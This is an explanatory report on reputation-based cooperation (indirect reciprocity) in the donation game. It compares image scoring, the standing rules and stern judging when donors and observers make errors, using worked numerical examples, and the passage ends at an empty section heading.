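# Image scoring, standing and stern judging: how reputation rules sustain cooperation and how errors undo them

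## The helping game, reputations and errors

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. People help those who are known for helping others, partly to earn the same reputation themselves. Biologists and economists study it because it may explain why people so often give something up to help strangers they will never see again, which kinship and friendship cannot explain. Whether reputation can explain this depends on how onlookers judge people by their actions. For instance, onlookers may or may not think worse of someone who refuses to help a known cheat. Theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules differ greatly in how well they sustain cooperation once people make mistakes.

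### Why refusing pays

Nearly all of this work uses the donation game. A *donor* meets a *recipient* and can either *help* or *refuse* (most papers write "cooperate" and "defect"). If the donor helps, the donor loses an amount c and the recipient gains a larger amount b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. The amounts stand for reproductive success in biology and for money in experiments. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes a version with Swiss students in which a gift cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4.

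Suppose the benefit to the recipient is b = 5 and the cost to the donor is c = 1. A donor who helps ends up at −1 and the recipient at 5, so the pair is 4 better off than after a refusal. The donor still does better by refusing, since 0 is more than −1. The same is true when two people are donor and recipient to each other at the same time. If both help, each gets 5 − 1 = 4, and if both refuse, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 5. Whatever the other person does, refusing is better by 1, the cost saved. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because two people who each follow their own interest get 0 when both could have had 4.

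Helping can be worthwhile when the same two people meet repeatedly, because each can return the other's help. This is called direct reciprocity. Its best-known strategy, tit for tat, is to help at the first meeting and then copy what the other person did last time. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone who always refuses gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while someone who helps gets 4 at every meeting. If each meeting has a probability w of leading to another, the helper expects 4/(1 − w) in total, which is more than 5 when w exceeds 1/5.

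When people rarely meet twice, w is close to zero and repayment can't sustain cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) point out in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* that much of modern trade, such as online auctions, is like this. They also consider whether people could punish the whole community instead. A player might help everybody until someone refuses them, then refuse everybody from then on. The harm eventually reaches the original cheat, but only after many rounds in which many innocent people suffer. If everybody instead stops helping after the first refusal anywhere, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Retaliation therefore has to target the person who refused, which requires people to know who did what.

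### Alexander's idea

The biologist Richard Alexander called the solution indirect reciprocity, a term he had used since 1977. In *Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he explained that the helper expects the return from someone other than the person helped. Robert Trivers, who set out the theory of direct reciprocity in 1971, had spoken of "generalized reciprocity". Alexander avoided that phrase because the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had used it for one-way giving with little or no expectation of return, such as a mother nursing her child. "Moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity," Alexander wrote, and he thought that they keep everyone in a group under continual assessment by everyone else.

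Alexander gave two examples. In one, A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. *The basis of morality* (Sigmund 2015) reports that later analysis found such circles fragile, because help returns by such an indirect route that almost anything can break the chain. In the other example, C sees A help B and later helps A, and A then helps C. The last step is direct reciprocity, so reputation only helps C choose a good partner. Later theorists removed that step by assuming that no two players ever meet twice. C helps A, D sees this and helps C, and so on. Cooperation can survive without the direct return, which was not obvious beforehand.

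The standard models leave out part of Alexander's theory. He thought that competition between groups had shaped human morality, and he counted the success of one's own group among the returns to a good deed, but the models have a single population and no rival groups. Sigmund calls them artificial devices, good for thought experiments but far from reality, and he doubts that Alexander would have found them of much use for evolutionary biology.

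### Labels and the rules that assign them

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, set out the shared model in its usual form, which goes back to the theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa. The population is very large, and every player is labelled either good or bad. In each round, two players are chosen at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor looks at the recipient's label and either helps or refuses. An *observer*, a third party who judges the donor, then gives the donor a new label. The recipient's label stays the same.

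This loop depends on two rules. The *action rule* determines whether a donor helps, given the labels. The *assessment rule* determines which label an observer then gives the donor. Together they make up a *social norm*. The most important action rule is that of the *discriminator*, who helps recipients they see as good and refuses those they see as bad.

Assessment rules differ in how much information they use. A first-order rule considers only whether the donor helped or refused, so there are 2² = 4 such rules. Nowak and Sigmund note that only one of them makes sense, the rule that labels helping good and refusing bad. A second-order rule also considers the recipient's label, which gives four cases and 2⁴ = 16 rules. A third-order rule adds the donor's own earlier label, which gives eight cases and 2⁸ = 256 rules. Action rules can also use both labels, and there are 16 of them. Combining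 the two kinds of rule gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 possible norms, from which Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified the "leading eight" as both stable and highly cooperative.

Four assessment rules come up again and again. The table gives the label that the donor earns under each.

| Assessment rule | Help a good recipient | Refuse a good recipient | Help a bad recipient | Refuse a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
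| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The rules all judge actions toward good recipients the same way. They differ only in the two right-hand columns, so *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes each rule by those two verdicts alone. Each verdict can take two values, so the four rules in the table are the only second-order rules that reward helping good recipients and penalize refusing to help them. Of the four, only image scoring ignores the recipient's label, so it is really a first-order rule.

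Suppose Ben has a bad label because he turned away a neighbour in good standing, and now he asks Anna for a lift. If Anna drives him, she comes out good under image scoring and simple standing, and bad under stern judging and shunning. If she refuses, she comes out bad under image scoring and shunning, and good under simple standing and stern judging. Under those last two rules, her refusal is a *justified refusal*, meaning that it leaves her good label intact.

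*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) introduced that name for the rule in the third row. Nowak and Sigmund use "standing" for a third-order rule, under which only a donor who was already good can refuse a bad recipient and stay good. The word "simple" marks the second-order version in the table.

### Three kinds of error

In a population of discriminators who all start out good, the first bad labels come from errors. Without errors, the discriminators would go on helping each other forever under any of the four rules.

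An *implementation error* happens, with probability ε, when a donor means to help but fails. For example, someone promises a friend a lift to the airport, but the car won't start. Glynatsi and colleagues give lack of resources as a typical cause. They assume that only donors who mean to help make this error, since a donor who means to refuse can always do so.

In a *perception error*, the observer misjudges what someone did. For example, a man stops beside a broken-down car, looks at the engine and walks on, and a woman across the street thinks he helped. The probability that an observer mistakes a refusal for help is δ. Glynatsi and colleagues single out this direction because people who refuse have a reason to mislead bystanders. Some studies also include the reverse, mistaking help for a refusal.

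In an *assessment error*, the observer sees the act correctly but assigns the opposite of the label the rule prescribes. For example, a satisfied guest means to give the host five stars but clicks one star instead. This error occurs with probability μ and can turn good into bad or bad into good.

Implementation, perception and assessment errors do different damage. After an implementation error, the recipient goes without help and the donor saves the cost. Perception and assessment errors change nobody's payoff in that round, only the donor's label. An assessment error always flips that label, but a perception error may not. When the recipient is bad, mistaking a refusal for help makes no difference under simple standing, where both acts earn a good label, or under shunning, where both earn a bad one.

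Papers use different symbols for these quantities. Glynatsi and colleagues write μ for assessment errors and use subscripted symbols for implementation and perception errors. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) uses ε for misperceived acts. In *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, e₂ is the chance of seeing the wrong act, while elsewhere it is the chance of assigning the wrong label. From here on, this report uses ε, δ and μ as defined above, whatever symbols the original papers used.

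### Public and private reputations

Reputations are *public* when everyone shares one label for each player, so if a label is wrong, it is wrong for everyone. eBay's feedback scores, an example Nowak and Sigmund use, come close to being public because members rate each other after a sale and anyone can look up the total.

Reputations are *private* when each observer keeps their own list, so observers can disagree. According to Schmid and colleagues, disagreement can start when observers see different interactions or when one of them misreads an interaction that both saw. Suppose Carla thinks Ben is good and Dan thinks he is bad, and both watch Anna refuse to help him. Under simple standing, Carla marks Anna down and Dan does not, so they now disagree about Anna too. Under image scoring, they would still agree about Anna, because that rule ignores Ben's reputation.

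Reputations in real communities probably fall somewhere between fully private and fully public. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) describes a model in which these are the two ends of one scale, and a community's position on it depends on how much people gossip between rounds of observation.

In both settings, the *share good*, or g, is the probability that a random player looks good to a random observer. With public reputations, this is the fraction of players who carry a good label.

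### Stability and the running example

Players in these models copy those who earn more rather than reasoning about what would be best, so a strategy spreads if it earns more than its rivals. A norm is *evolutionarily stable* if, once it is common, players who follow it earn more than players who follow any rare alternative. When reputations are public, Glynatsi and colleagues need to check only alternatives that act differently, because a lone newcomer cannot change labels that the whole population shares.

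Many papers narrow the contest to three strategies: always help, always refuse, and discriminate. A norm has to withstand both of the first two. People who always refuse save 1 each time they are the donor, so the norm holds only if they lose more than that in help because of their bad labels. People who always help are an indirect threat. Nowak and Sigmund explain that if unconditional helpers become too common, there are not enough discriminators left to turn refusers away, and refusers can take over.

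A stable population does not necessarily cooperate. A population in which everyone always refuses to help is also stable, because nobody acts on labels, so anyone who helps others in order to earn a good label gets nothing back and does worse than those who refuse. The stability test also does not explain how a norm became common. An analysis of each rule must therefore establish both whether discriminators can resist their rivals and how much they help each other while they do.

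The same population will serve to compare the rules throughout. Everyone is a discriminator, b = 5 and c = 1 (so b/c = 5), ε = μ = 0.02, and δ = 0. These are the values that Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, use for most of their results. Start with public reputations. A donor who meets a good recipient means to help, and can come out with a good label in two ways: the help succeeds and the observer labels it correctly, or the help fails and the observer wrongly marks the failure as good. The chance is

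(1 − ε)(1 − μ) + εμ = 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608

under all four rules. A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses, and here the last column of the table decides. The chance of a good label is 0.98 under simple standing and stern judging, and 0.02 under image scoring and shunning. Call this chance p. Since a donor meets a good recipient with probability g, the share good settles where

g = 0.9608 g + p (1 − g).

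Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player gives help with probability 0.98g and receives it equally often on average, so the average payoff is 0.98g × (5 − 1) = 3.92g. This would be 3.92 if every label were good, and each bad label lowers it.

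## Image scoring: judging the act alone

Image scoring is the simplest of the four rules because it ignores the recipient's label. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, two papers issued together, showed that it could still support cooperation among players who never meet again. They also noticed its main weakness, which turned out to be serious when donors make mistakes.

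### The 1998 simulations

Each player in these simulations starts with a numerical score of 0, which rises by 1 each time they help and falls by 1 each time they refuse. A player's strategy is a threshold, k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5 and thresholds from −5 to +6, so a player with k = −5 helps everybody and a player with k = +6 helps nobody. Nowak and Sigmund call a threshold of 0 or lower cooperative, because players with such a threshold help newcomers, whose score is 0.

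They simulated a population of 100 with b = 1 and c = 0.1, so b/c was 10, twice the ratio in the running example. In each generation the computer drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, so each player took part in 2.5 interactions on average. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the offspring inherited their parents' thresholds, and all scores went back to 0.

In a population that started with a random mix of thresholds, k = −4, −1 and 0 dominated after 20 generations. After 150 generations almost everyone had k = 0, and after 166 no other threshold was left. Players with k = 0, the strictest cooperative threshold, help newcomers but turn away anyone who has refused help more often than given it.

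Nowak and Sigmund found that about two interactions per lifetime were enough for cooperation, even though a player with two interactions can suffer for a refusal only if they are the donor first and the recipient second, which has a probability of 1/4.

The outcome was less stable when they added mutation, giving each offspring a 0.001 chance of a random new threshold, and raised the number of pairs to 300 per generation. Over ten million generations, the population cycled. While nearly everyone has k = 0 or −1, almost nobody has a negative score, so players with k = −4 or −5, who help practically anyone, do just as well and can spread by chance. Once they are common, players who never help can exploit them and take over. Strict discriminators eventually displace the players who never help, and the cycle starts again. When Nowak and Sigmund removed the unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted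 much longer.

All of this assumes that everybody knows everybody's score. In another set of simulations, only the recipient and about ten random onlookers learned what a donor had done, and players treated anyone they knew nothing about as having a score of 0. Each player now took part in 20 interactions on average. The average share of players with cooperative thresholds was 90% in populations of 20, 47% in populations of 50 and 18% in populations of 100. Ten onlookers are half of a population of 20 but a tenth of a population of 100, so a refuser in the larger group is more likely to meet a donor who hasn't heard about the refusal.

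### How much donors need to know

Nowak and Sigmund reduced the scores to two labels, good and bad, to find out exactly how much players must know to sustain cooperation. A player's label depends only on their latest act as donor. A discriminator knows a recipient's label with probability q and otherwise assumes the recipient is good.

Suppose that almost everyone is a discriminator and nobody makes errors. A player who refuses saves c. At the player's next turn as recipient, the donor knows about the refusal with probability q, and the player then misses out on b. Over a long life, with as many turns as recipient as turns as donor, refusing therefore loses more than it saves if qb > c, that is, if

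q > c/b.

In the running example, donors must know the labels of more than a fifth of the people they meet. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, under which helping relatives can evolve if their relatedness to the helper exceeds c/b. Here, the share of labels known takes the place of relatedness.

Players also have to live long enough for a bad label to harm them. In the version where each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, the average number of rounds has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, this is 1.5 rounds if donors know every label (q = 1), 2.3 if they know half (q = 1/2), and 9 if they know a quarter (q = 1/4).

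The model assumes that discriminators trust strangers, and Nowak and Sigmund showed that selection favours this trust. They compared discriminators who differed in how often they gave strangers the benefit of the doubt. When discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, a player who helps a stranger gains more from the good label than it gives up by helping, so the more trusting type spreads. Nowak and Sigmund liken the first act of help to an entrance fee for the club of good players.

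Even with enough knowledge and enough rounds, refusers can spread when there are too many unconditional helpers. Suppose a few refusers appear in a population of discriminators and unconditional helpers. The game has exactly two rounds and no errors, each player is donor once and recipient once per round, and b = 5 and c = 1. The refusers die out at once if more than 40% of the population are discriminators, and take over if less than 25% are.

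When discriminators make up between 25% and 40% of the population, refusers do well at first by exploiting the unconditional helpers. As the unconditional helpers become rarer, the refusers meet more discriminators and die out. The population is then better protected than before because it has a larger share of discriminators. Cooperation is safer if refusers turn up often, because the share of discriminators can drift below 25% if they stay away for long.

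### How one failed lift spreads

None of these models includes errors, and a single error can do a lot of damage. Suppose Anna, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva are all discriminators with good labels, and everybody knows everybody's label.

1. Anna means to give Ben a lift, but her car won't start. Anna is now bad.
2. Anna asks Carla for help. Carla refuses because Anna is bad, and becomes bad herself.
3. Carla asks Dan, who refuses her and becomes bad.
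4. Dan asks Eva, who refuses him and becomes bad.

Four of the five now have bad labels, though nobody meant to refuse a good person. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, point out that this is inconsistent, because the people who condemn a donor for refusing a bad recipient would have refused that recipient too.

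If Anna next meets Ben, who is still good, and manages to help him, she becomes good again. But such recoveries can't stop bad labels from accumulating. If no further error occurs, a discriminator helps a good recipient and becomes good, or refuses a bad one and becomes bad, so the donor's new label always matches the recipient's. On average, this copying leaves the share of good labels unchanged, because as many donors go from bad to good as from good to bad. Failed attempts to help then add bad labels that nothing offsets.

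If each player is the donor once per round, the share of good players is therefore multiplied by 1 − ε every round, and in the long run everyone is bad and nobody helps. With ε = 0.02, the share falls from 1 to 0.82 after 10 rounds, 0.49 after 35 and 0.13 after 100.

### The share good when everyone discriminates

Observers' mistakes slow this decline, because an assessment error can turn a bad label into a good one. In the equation at the end of the previous section, p, the chance of a good label after meeting a bad recipient, is μ under image scoring. The share good therefore settles where

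g = [(1 − ε)(1 − μ) + εμ] g + μ (1 − g).

Collecting the terms in g gives

g = μ / [1 − (1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)].

In the running example, the share of good labels is 0.02/(1 − 0.96 × 0.98) = 0.02/0.0592, or about 0.34. About two thirds of the labels are therefore bad, even though each kind of error happens only one time in fifty. The average payoff is 3.92 × 0.34, or about 1.3, which is about a third of what the players would earn if every label were good.

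The table shows how g and the average payoff depend on the two error rates, again with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Implementation error ε | Assessment error μ | Share good g | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Making both errors twenty times rarer hardly changes g, the share good. When errors are rare, g is close to μ/(2μ + ε), which depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. More accurate observers therefore lower g if donors fail as often as before. With donors failing in 2% of cases, cutting assessment errors from 2% to 0.1% lowers g from 0.34 to 0.05. Successful lies raise g in the same way as assessment errors. If μ = 0 but observers mistake 2% of refusals for help (δ = 0.02), g settles at about 0.51.

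Ignorance helps as well. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, analyse discriminators who know a recipient's label with probability q and help everyone they know nothing about. Such a donor means to help with probability 1 − q + qg. Without assessment errors, the donor comes out good whenever the help succeeds, so g = (1 − ε)(1 − q + qg), which gives

g = (1 − ε)(1 − q) / [1 − (1 − ε)q].

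With ε = 0.02, the share of good players is 0 if donors know every label, 0.83 if they know 90% of them, and 0.96 if they know half. Each time a donor unknowingly helps a bad recipient, a chain of refusals ends. So donors need to know enough labels to make refusing unprofitable, but if they know them all, cooperation among discriminators collapses.

Whole-number scores protect cooperation in a different way, because a player with a score of 3 can refuse three times before dropping below 0. Nowak and Sigmund studied a population without errors in which everyone has the threshold k = 0 and some players start with negative scores. Everyone ends up helping as long as fewer than about 74% start below 0. With only two labels, the population does not recover in this way, because each donor's new label copies the recipient's, which leaves the share of good players where it started.

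### The objection that nobody gains by refusing the bad

Even if bad labels didn't spread, it is unclear why anyone would be a discriminator. In *Evolution of Cooperation through Indirect Reciprocity* (2001), the biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected that a self-interested donor has no reason to care about the recipient's score, because observers judge the donor only on whether they helped. Whatever the recipient's score, the donor gives up the same amount by helping and earns the same good label. The donor should therefore help every recipient if the label is worth more than what they give up, and none if it is worth less.

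In the running example, suppose everyone else discriminates, so that g = 0.34. Someone who always helps has a good label 96% of the time. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, this person receives 4.71 on average and gives up 0.98, for a net payoff of 3.73. A discriminator nets 1.32, and someone who always refuses nets 0.10. Unconditional helpers therefore spread, and as they do, a good label becomes less valuable because they ignore it. Once discriminators make up less than about 21% of the population, always refusing yields a higher payoff than always helping. At that point 95% of labels are good and nearly everyone gets help, but refusers can take over.

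Nowak and Sigmund had already run simulations in which donors could consider their own scores, and the results fit the objection. In one set, donors helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was below some limit. When everyone knew all the scores, the most common strategy was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while one's own score was below 1. These players gave help to repair their own reputations and stopped when a better one was no longer useful. Help still occurred in 55% of interactions. In another set, donors considered only their own scores and ignored the recipient's, as Leimar and Hammerstein's argument recommends. Help then occurred in less than 0.1% of interactions, because a good score doesn't bring help if donors ignore it. Everyone benefits when others discriminate, but each player would rather not do it themselves.

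Leimar and Hammerstein tested their argument by simulating a population divided into groups, with some migration between them. They concluded that the success of image scoring in 1998 had depended heavily on chance. In a single population of 100 where helping reduces the donor's fitness only slightly, random drift can keep strategies common even when selection does not favour them. In their simulations, image scoring generally lost to strategies based on standing, which excuse a donor for refusing a bad recipient. In 2003 Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd concluded from a mathematical analysis, *A tale of two defectors*, that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when errors occur.

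### Whether scoring can survive errors

In *The Logic of Reprobation*, Brandt and Sigmund (2004) compared scoring, standing and other rules in extensive simulations. Each simulated player kept a private opinion of every other player, and had their own way of judging what they saw and deciding whether to help. Standing did better than scoring by most measures, but scoring could still sustain cooperation despite errors.

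Brandt and Sigmund compare the problem to costly punishment. A discriminator who refuses to help a bad recipient punishes that person but loses their own good label. In laboratory experiments, people punish wrongdoers at their own expense, even as bystanders, so people might also refuse bad recipients despite the damage to their own label. But something must still keep this habit from dying out when people who always help earn more.

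A stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers could sustain cooperation, since not everybody has to follow the same norm. Discriminators must earn as much as unconditional helpers, and both must earn more than refusers. Brandt and Sigmund found that whether this is possible depends on seemingly technical assumptions about how long players live and when they start.

Many models assume that all players start together and play each round at the same time. Brandt and Sigmund report that if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, or follows a Poisson distribution (a bell-like spread around an average), a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers keeps refusers out even when donors make errors. If the chance of another round is constant, as in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, no mixture is secure. When discriminators and unconditional helpers earn the same, refusers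 earn the same too, so a small random disturbance can let the refusers take over.

The reason is the timing of refusals. Everyone starts with a good label and bad labels build up over time, so discriminators refuse more often in later rounds. When the number of rounds is fixed, a bad label does less harm towards the end, and none in the last round. Discriminators thus refuse more when refusing does them little harm, while unconditional helpers continue to give up payoff to help until the end. This gives discriminators a small advantage that can make up for the good labels they lose. When the chance of another round never changes, a bad label does equal harm in every round, and discriminators gain nothing by refusing late.

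Suppose that everyone plays exactly five rounds, once as donor and once as recipient in each. Let b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.02, with everyone good at the start, all labels known and no assessment errors. The population settles at about 28% discriminators and 72% unconditional helpers. A refuser earns about 0.5 less than either type over the five rounds, so refusers can't invade. But if the share of discriminators drops below about 25.5%, refusers earn more than unconditional helpers. The mixture is stable, but that threshold is less than three percentage points away, and random drift could easily push a small population below it.

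Brandt and Sigmund doubt that games played in step occur much outside the laboratory. In real communities, people arrive at different times, and a newcomer may meet someone who arrived years earlier. A donor is then as likely to meet a bad recipient early in life as late, so discriminators lose the benefit of refusing late. The mixture is insecure again, this time however the number of rounds is distributed.

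They mention that cooperation can be secure even with staggered arrivals if players learn about more people as they get older. Young discriminators know few labels and help almost everyone, while older ones recognize more of the bad players and refuse them, so refusals again shift towards the end of life. The assumption is plausible for many communities, but cooperation under image scoring then depends on how knowledge grows with age, and the rule itself does not guarantee that growth.

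## Standing: excusing refusals to the bad

Under image scoring, discriminators lose their good label whenever they refuse to help a bad recipient. Twelve years before Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, the economist Robert Sugden described a rule in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986) that lets people refuse to help a cheat without losing their good label.

### Sugden's mutual-aid rule

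Sugden based his game on a custom of some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a voluntary collection when one of them fell ill or got hurt. He restates the game in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019). In each round one randomly chosen worker is sick, and all the others decide whether to contribute. Everyone starts in *good standing*, and the rule requires contributions only for a sick worker who is in good standing. Workers who fail to make a required contribution lose their own good standing, and they regain it by making a required contribution later. Workers who refuse to contribute for someone in bad standing keep whatever standing they had.

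Marietta Leina (2024), in *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, works out when this rule holds if each recipient has a single donor. In every round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, and the game continues with probability w. A donor who follows the rule gives up c now and can expect (b − c)/2 in each later round. A donor who refuses now and ever after gets nothing. Following the rule is therefore better if

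−c + [(b − c)/2] × w/(1 − w) > 0, that is, if w > 2c/(b + c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, the game must continue with a probability of more than 1/3. If players find a partner in only half of the rounds, this threshold rises to 1/2.

Helping may also cost some people more than others. In one of Marietta Leina's examples, the benefit is 1 and the players' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If w = 0.8, the population can settle into a state where the half with costs below 0.5 stay in good standing and help each other, while the other half never help and never get help. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody helps, whatever the value of w.

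Sugden's rule treats people who are unable to help the same as people who refuse. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf considered adding members who can never contribute. The group could count these members as always in good standing. Sugden agrees that following the rule would still be in everyone else's interest, as long as there are not too many of them.

### Where the chain of refusals stops

Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan are again discriminators with good labels, and everybody knows everybody's label.

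1. Anna means to give Ben a lift, but her car won't start. Anna is now bad.
2. Anna asks Carla for help. Carla refuses because Anna is bad, and stays good.
3. Carla asks Dan, who helps her.

Under image scoring, Carla's refusal made her bad too, and the bad label then spread to Dan. Under standing, the label stops with Anna, who becomes good again as soon as she helps someone good. Standing does not excuse her original failure, though. Observers can't tell whether her battery was really flat, so she has to make up for a refusal she never intended.

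In the running example, a discriminator who meets a bad recipient comes out good with probability p = 0.98 under simple standing. The share good therefore settles at

g = 0.98/(1 − 0.9608 + 0.98) = 0.98/1.0192, or about 0.96.

The average payoff is 3.77, compared with 1.32 under image scoring. If both kinds of error become twenty times rarer, g rises to 0.998, whereas under image scoring g stayed at about a third.

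### Three rules called standing

Glynatsi and colleagues' list of the leading eight includes three kinds of standing: standing (L1), consistent standing (L2) and simple standing (L3). Under all three rules, donors should help good recipients, and a donor who refuses one is labelled bad. A good donor should refuse a bad recipient. The table shows the donor's new label when the recipient is bad. Its last row is "staying" (L7), which is how Marietta Leina formalizes Sugden's mutual-aid rule.

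| Rule | Good donor helps | Good donor refuses | Bad donor helps | Bad donor refuses | What a bad donor should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing (L1) | good | good | good | bad | help |
| Consistent standing (L2) | bad | good | good | bad | help |
| Simple standing (L3) | good | good | good | good | refuse |
| Staying (L7) | good | good | bad | bad | refuse |

Consistent standing differs from standing only in that it gives a bad reputation to a good donor who helps a bad recipient.

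The rules differ on whether a bad player can become good when another bad player asks for help. Suppose Ben and Eva are both bad, and Eva asks Ben for a lift. Under standing and consistent standing, Ben has to drive her to become good. Under simple standing, he becomes good whether he drives her or refuses. Under staying, he remains bad either way and has to wait until someone good needs his help.

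Sugden himself gave a different answer for two players who meet repeatedly. *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a book chapter on the website of the UN's food agency (FAO), quotes his strategy, which he called T1. Under T1, players help if their partner is in good standing or if they themselves are not. An offender must therefore help anyone, as under standing (L1), and Sugden regarded this help as reparation. The reparation is only partial, because the injured partner missed out on b and saves only c by refusing in the next round. A community could demand two or three rounds of reparation instead. If it demands too little, people will cheat deliberately, and if it demands too much, offenders may decide that good standing is not worth regaining. Leimar and Hammerstein's version of standing applies the same duty to large populations.

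The duty matters most when everyone is bad. Marietta Leina points out that a population that starts this way cannot recover under Sugden's mutual-aid rule, because players regain good standing only by helping someone good, and there is nobody good to help. Under standing and consistent standing, all the donors try to help, and most become good immediately. Under simple standing, all the donors become good by refusing to help.

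Under Sugden's rule, observers' mistakes would let a population with no good players recover, because each player wrongly labelled good gives bad donors someone to help. With the running example's error rates and one turn as donor per round, the share of good players, g, climbs from 0 to about 0.94 in eight rounds. In the long run, g is about 0.96 under all four rules because bad players rarely meet each other.

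### Why standing survives errors

The two defectors in Panchanathan and Boyd's *A tale of two defectors* refuse to help for different reasons. One refuses a person in good standing and the other refuses a person in bad standing, but image scoring gives both a bad label. The paper describes the extra knowledge that standing requires as information about intent, which observers can infer from the recipient's label.

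In the model, donors make implementation errors and the chance of another round never changes, so a good label is worth the same amount in every round. This amount, V, is the help a player can expect to receive with a good label minus the help the player can expect with a bad one.

Image scoring fails here because, as Leimar and Hammerstein argued, donors should help everyone if V is greater than c and no one if V is smaller. Without errors, this does no harm in a population of discriminators, because there are no bad recipients. Errors produce bad recipients, and discriminators lose out by refusing to help them.

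Under standing, helping a good recipient still brings V at a cost of c. But a donor in good standing who meets a bad recipient keeps the good label whether or not they help, so helping would cost c and bring nothing. As long as V is greater than c, the donor does best by helping the good and refusing the bad. Discriminators therefore no longer have to make a sacrifice to punish anyone, and Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that standing is evolutionarily stable.

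In the running example, the benefit of helping a good recipient is well above the cost. Suppose each donor is a recipient once before being a donor again. Under simple standing, helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good label from 0.02 to 0.98. That increase is worth 0.96 × 0.98 × 5, or about 4.7, compared with a cost of 1.

The margin shrinks when labels are hard to learn, and Panchanathan and Boyd stress how sensitive such systems are to the supply of information. If donors know only a share q of the labels and help everyone else, V falls to 4.7q, which is less than the cost when q is below about 0.21. Donors thus need to know roughly as many labels under standing as under image scoring, but standing has the advantage of tolerating errors.

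### What an observer has to know

Simple standing is a second-order rule, and standing and consistent standing are third-order rules, so all three require observers to know more than image scoring does. Milinski thinks this is too much to ask. If Carla's last act was to refuse Anna, an observer who wants to know whether Carla is in good standing has to find out whether Anna deserved it. If Anna's last act was also a refusal, the observer needs to know whom she refused and whether that person deserved it, and so on. A single missing record can make it impossible to judge Carla. Missing records affect image scores much less, because a score of +15 will stay positive if a few acts go unrecorded.

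The regress arises only if people work out standing from a history of acts. In the models, observers instead store one label per person. When Carla refuses Anna, an observer looks up Anna's current label, gives Carla a new label and can then forget the episode. Anna's label already contains everything about her past that the rule uses.

People who do search the records can often stop early. Under standing and simple standing, helping always earns a good label, so the search ends at the first act of help they find. In a population where almost everyone helps, that is usually the first record they check. Searches get long when refusals are common, which is also when people most need to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones.

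Stored labels work only if someone observes each act and updates the label before the person's next interaction, and everyone uses the same updated label. Milinski calls a world of publicly known good and bad labels "a perfect world". An online marketplace could come close to this by storing a label for every member, but villagers who rely on memory and hearsay could not.

### Who pays for the labels

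Keeping labels up to date takes time and effort, and people can leave this work to others. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, suppose that some discriminators each pay k per round for a shared assessment system, while others use its labels without paying. Both types treat recipients the same way, so they have equally good labels and give and receive the same amount of help. Those who don't pay are therefore better off by exactly k. The payers die out, and the labels and cooperation disappear with them.

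This is a second-order free-rider problem, because the evaders help others but don't contribute to the system that makes helping worthwhile. It arises under any assessment rule, including image scoring. Standing makes it more serious only to the extent that the extra information it needs takes more effort to collect.

Sasaki and colleagues propose collecting the money in advance. Before each game, players can pay k into a central account. Anyone who doesn't pay gets a second label, "nasty", and discriminators help only people who are both good and "nice". A lone evader in a population of payers then receives nothing. Under simple standing, and without assessment errors, a population of payers is stable if

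[(1 − ε)/(1 + ε)] × (b − c) > k.

With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.02, players would accept a fee of up to 3.84 per round, nearly everything they gain from cooperating. But stability does not guarantee that payers take over. In an example with b = 1.5, c = 1, ε = 0.01 and k = 0.3, about 61.5% of the possible starting mixtures led to a population of only payers.

The remedy requires an institution that can collect fees and record who has paid. In the basic model this record is perfect, but Sasaki and colleagues find that errors in it don't change the main result. They are less sure about players who pay the fee themselves but also help good people who haven't paid. As long as everyone pays, these lenient players earn as much as the others, so they can become common by chance. Evaders could then exploit them. Preliminary results suggest that errors in the record would put the lenient players at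 a disadvantage.

### When people meet again

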